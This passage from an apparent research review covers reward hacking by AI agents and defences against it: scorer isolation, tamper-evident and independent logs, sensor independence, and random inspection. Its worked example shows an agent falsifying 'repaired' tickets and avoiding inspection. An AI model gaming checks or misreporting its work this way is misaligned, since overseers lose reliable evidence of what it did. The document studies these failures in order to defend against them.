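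| Scorer | Cheating succeeds, scorer's code hidden | Cheating succeeds, scorer's code visible | Honest attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Moved and repaired | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Much of the protection therefore came from secrecy, since separation alone hardly hindered a model that could read the scorer's code. The repair company shouldn't count on secrecy for long, because its agent can see which tickets pass the check and gradually work out what the monitoring program looks for.

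### How long can isolation hold?

Everitt and colleagues have doubts about isolation because any substantial real-world task needs a complicated mechanism to decide whether the agent has completed it, and the agent may be able to influence some part of that mechanism. The designer has to protect every part, because a capable enough agent could exploit a single gap.

The results from Zeng and colleagues partly support this. When the attackers could see the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the repaired scorers in 40% of attempts and Opus 5 in 63%, so a defence that works fairly well against one model can work much less well against another. But the repairs, written by a model weaker than the attackers, still cut the attackers' success by a third or more, even when the attackers could see the code.

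There is a strong case for isolation as one layer among several. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools. File protection, access restrictions and stricter checks on each step together cut the share of runs with any exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The best single measure reduced exploits by about 42%, and all of them together by 88%. Thaman still expects diminishing returns as models improve. All 13 models also used exploits more on harder versions of the tasks, where honest work takes longer, and hard tasks are often the ones people most want to delegate.

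Isolation also supports the reward designs described earlier, which assume that the agent can't corrupt certain parts of the system. For now, ordinary security is the obvious way to protect those parts. Everitt and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on isolation alone, but those reasons don't justify letting the agent write to a status field.

### Who writes the log?

Locking a record is useful only if the record was right to begin with. The harness usually writes the record of an AI agent's run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

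One common proposal is to protect the log with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that any later edit can be detected. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other half. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

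*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that companies deploying agents make their logs tamper-evident, which is sensible but reveals only edits made after an entry is recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that although a single authenticated entry can prove that an agent broke a rule, even a signed log can't prove compliance, because it doesn't show events that it never recorded. Proving compliance requires independent records that would have captured any violation.

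Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with logs they had kept outside the harness, and found 33 (9%) that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these in 84 records, while the other four harnesses produced 2 in 281. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. These gaps omit steps without adding false successes, but an auditor who found one might easily suspect the agent of covering something up.

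Careful reading misses many alterations to a record, but comparing the record with a separate log can expose nearly all of them. When Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 records, the model with the fewest false alarms detected 49% of the changes, and human readers detected 37%. The researchers also kept a log, in a place the harness couldn't alter, of the messages between the harness and the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing this log with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

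They also built a harness that reported a failed test to the model as passed and wrote the same false result in its own record. The log of messages then contained the false result too, but the log of processes still held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

These tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the method generally relies on an honest operator for the outside log. The method could matter most for self-improving agents, which can edit the harness that records them. The repair company could use a second log to tell whether the agent or the monitoring program wrote "repaired" in a field, but not whether the machine works.

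### Three sensors, one database

The company could get independent evidence about the machine itself by requiring three sensors to agree. Suppose the agent can fool each sensor with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that it fools all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose all three sensors write to one database, and the agent can edit that database with probability 0.1. One edit can falsify all three readings, so the chance of a complete forgery is again 0.1, and the two extra sensors add no protection.

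Even a small shared weakness can dominate. If c is the chance that a single action falsifies everything, and the sensors are otherwise independent, the chance of a complete forgery is

c + (1 − c) × 0.001.

With c at 1%, this comes to about 0.011, which is 11 times the figure for fully separate sensors. The company would gain more by giving each sensor its own storage and access controls than by buying a fourth sensor.

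Separate equipment doesn't guarantee independence either. The figure of 0.1 might mean that the agent understands one in ten types of machine well enough to fake any reading from them. It would then fool all three sensors on those machines and none on the others, and the chance of a complete forgery would still be 0.1.

Adding sensors also causes more good work to be rejected. If each of three sensors wrongly reports a fault on 5% of working machines, independently of the others, requiring all three to show success rejects about 14% of real repairs.

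### Inspecting some of the machines

An inspector who visits a machine doesn't need the database at all. Suppose the company inspects a random fraction q of the tickets, and a false entry that the inspector finds earns nothing and costs the agent L points. The average reward for falsifying a ticket is then

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(1 + L).

An agent that overwrites every ticket gives up its honest average of 0.7 points. Overwriting everything stops paying when 1 − q(1 + L) falls below 0.7, which happens when

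q > 0.3/(1 + L).

An agent that makes its 70 honest repairs and falsifies only the other 30 tickets gives up nothing, because an honestly recorded failure earns no points. This selective falsification stops paying only when

q > 1/(1 + L).

| Cost of a false entry | Overwriting every ticket stops paying above | Falsifying only failed repairs stops paying above |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 15% inspected | 50% inspected |
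| L = 5 | 5% inspected | about 17% inspected |

A company that inspects 10% of tickets with L = 5 would therefore deter the agent from falsifying every ticket, but not from falsifying only the ones it fails to repair. A false entry would earn 0.4 points on average, which is less than honest work but more than an admitted failure. The agent would average 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 points per ticket. All 100 tickets would be marked "repaired" before inspection, and the inspectors would find about 3 of the 30 false ones.

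The calculation assumes that the agent can't predict or influence the check. If it can find out which tickets the inspector will choose, it can falsify only the others, and no penalty will deter it. It might also mislead the inspector. If the inspector recognises only a share d of the false entries they examine, each threshold rises by a factor of 1/d. With L = 1 and d = 0.5, inspecting every ticket would only make selective falsification break even.

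The inspection results also have to reach the reward before the company trains on it, or they will come too late to deter anything.

### Why a machine is harder to protect than a test file

Researchers can keep a clean copy of a test file, run it as often as they like, and discard the environment in which the agent worked. The repair company has no clean copy of a customer's machine and can't recreate past conditions to test whether a repair would have held. The agent also has to handle the machine to repair it, so no barrier can keep it away from everything the sensors measure. If the agent tapes a photograph over a camera lens, a database that is read-only to the agent will still store the image of the photograph.

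Locking the database protects the path from the sensor to the reward. In a coding task, most of the danger is often on that path, because the program under test and the test itself are both files. With physical equipment, much of the danger is between the machine and the sensor, where access controls have no effect.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that realism makes this problem worse. Benchmarks have moved from fixed questions to simulated environments, then to working software systems and live tasks. Each step has made the tests more realistic but has also given agents more to observe and influence, so designers have more to verify. Shao and colleagues add that a faulty scoring path can produce a misleading score even if the agent does not act strategically.

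Outcomes outside a sandbox also depend more on interpretation. Zheng and colleagues note that a web page may be legitimate evidence in one task but leak the answers in another. A customer's message that a machine works is good evidence if the customer tried the machine, but poor evidence if the agent told the customer what to write. File permissions can't distinguish between these two messages, which could be identical.

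One option is to let the other parties to a transaction keep the record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that every outside service an agent uses should sign a receipt for the interaction it observed and publish the receipt in encrypted form for the agent's owner to check later. The design is meant to stop the agent and its operator from forging receipts, even if they control all of the agent's software. A parts supplier's receipt could prove that the agent ordered a fuse. But the supplier never sees the machine, so its receipt can't show that anyone fitted the fuse or that the fuse fixed the fault.
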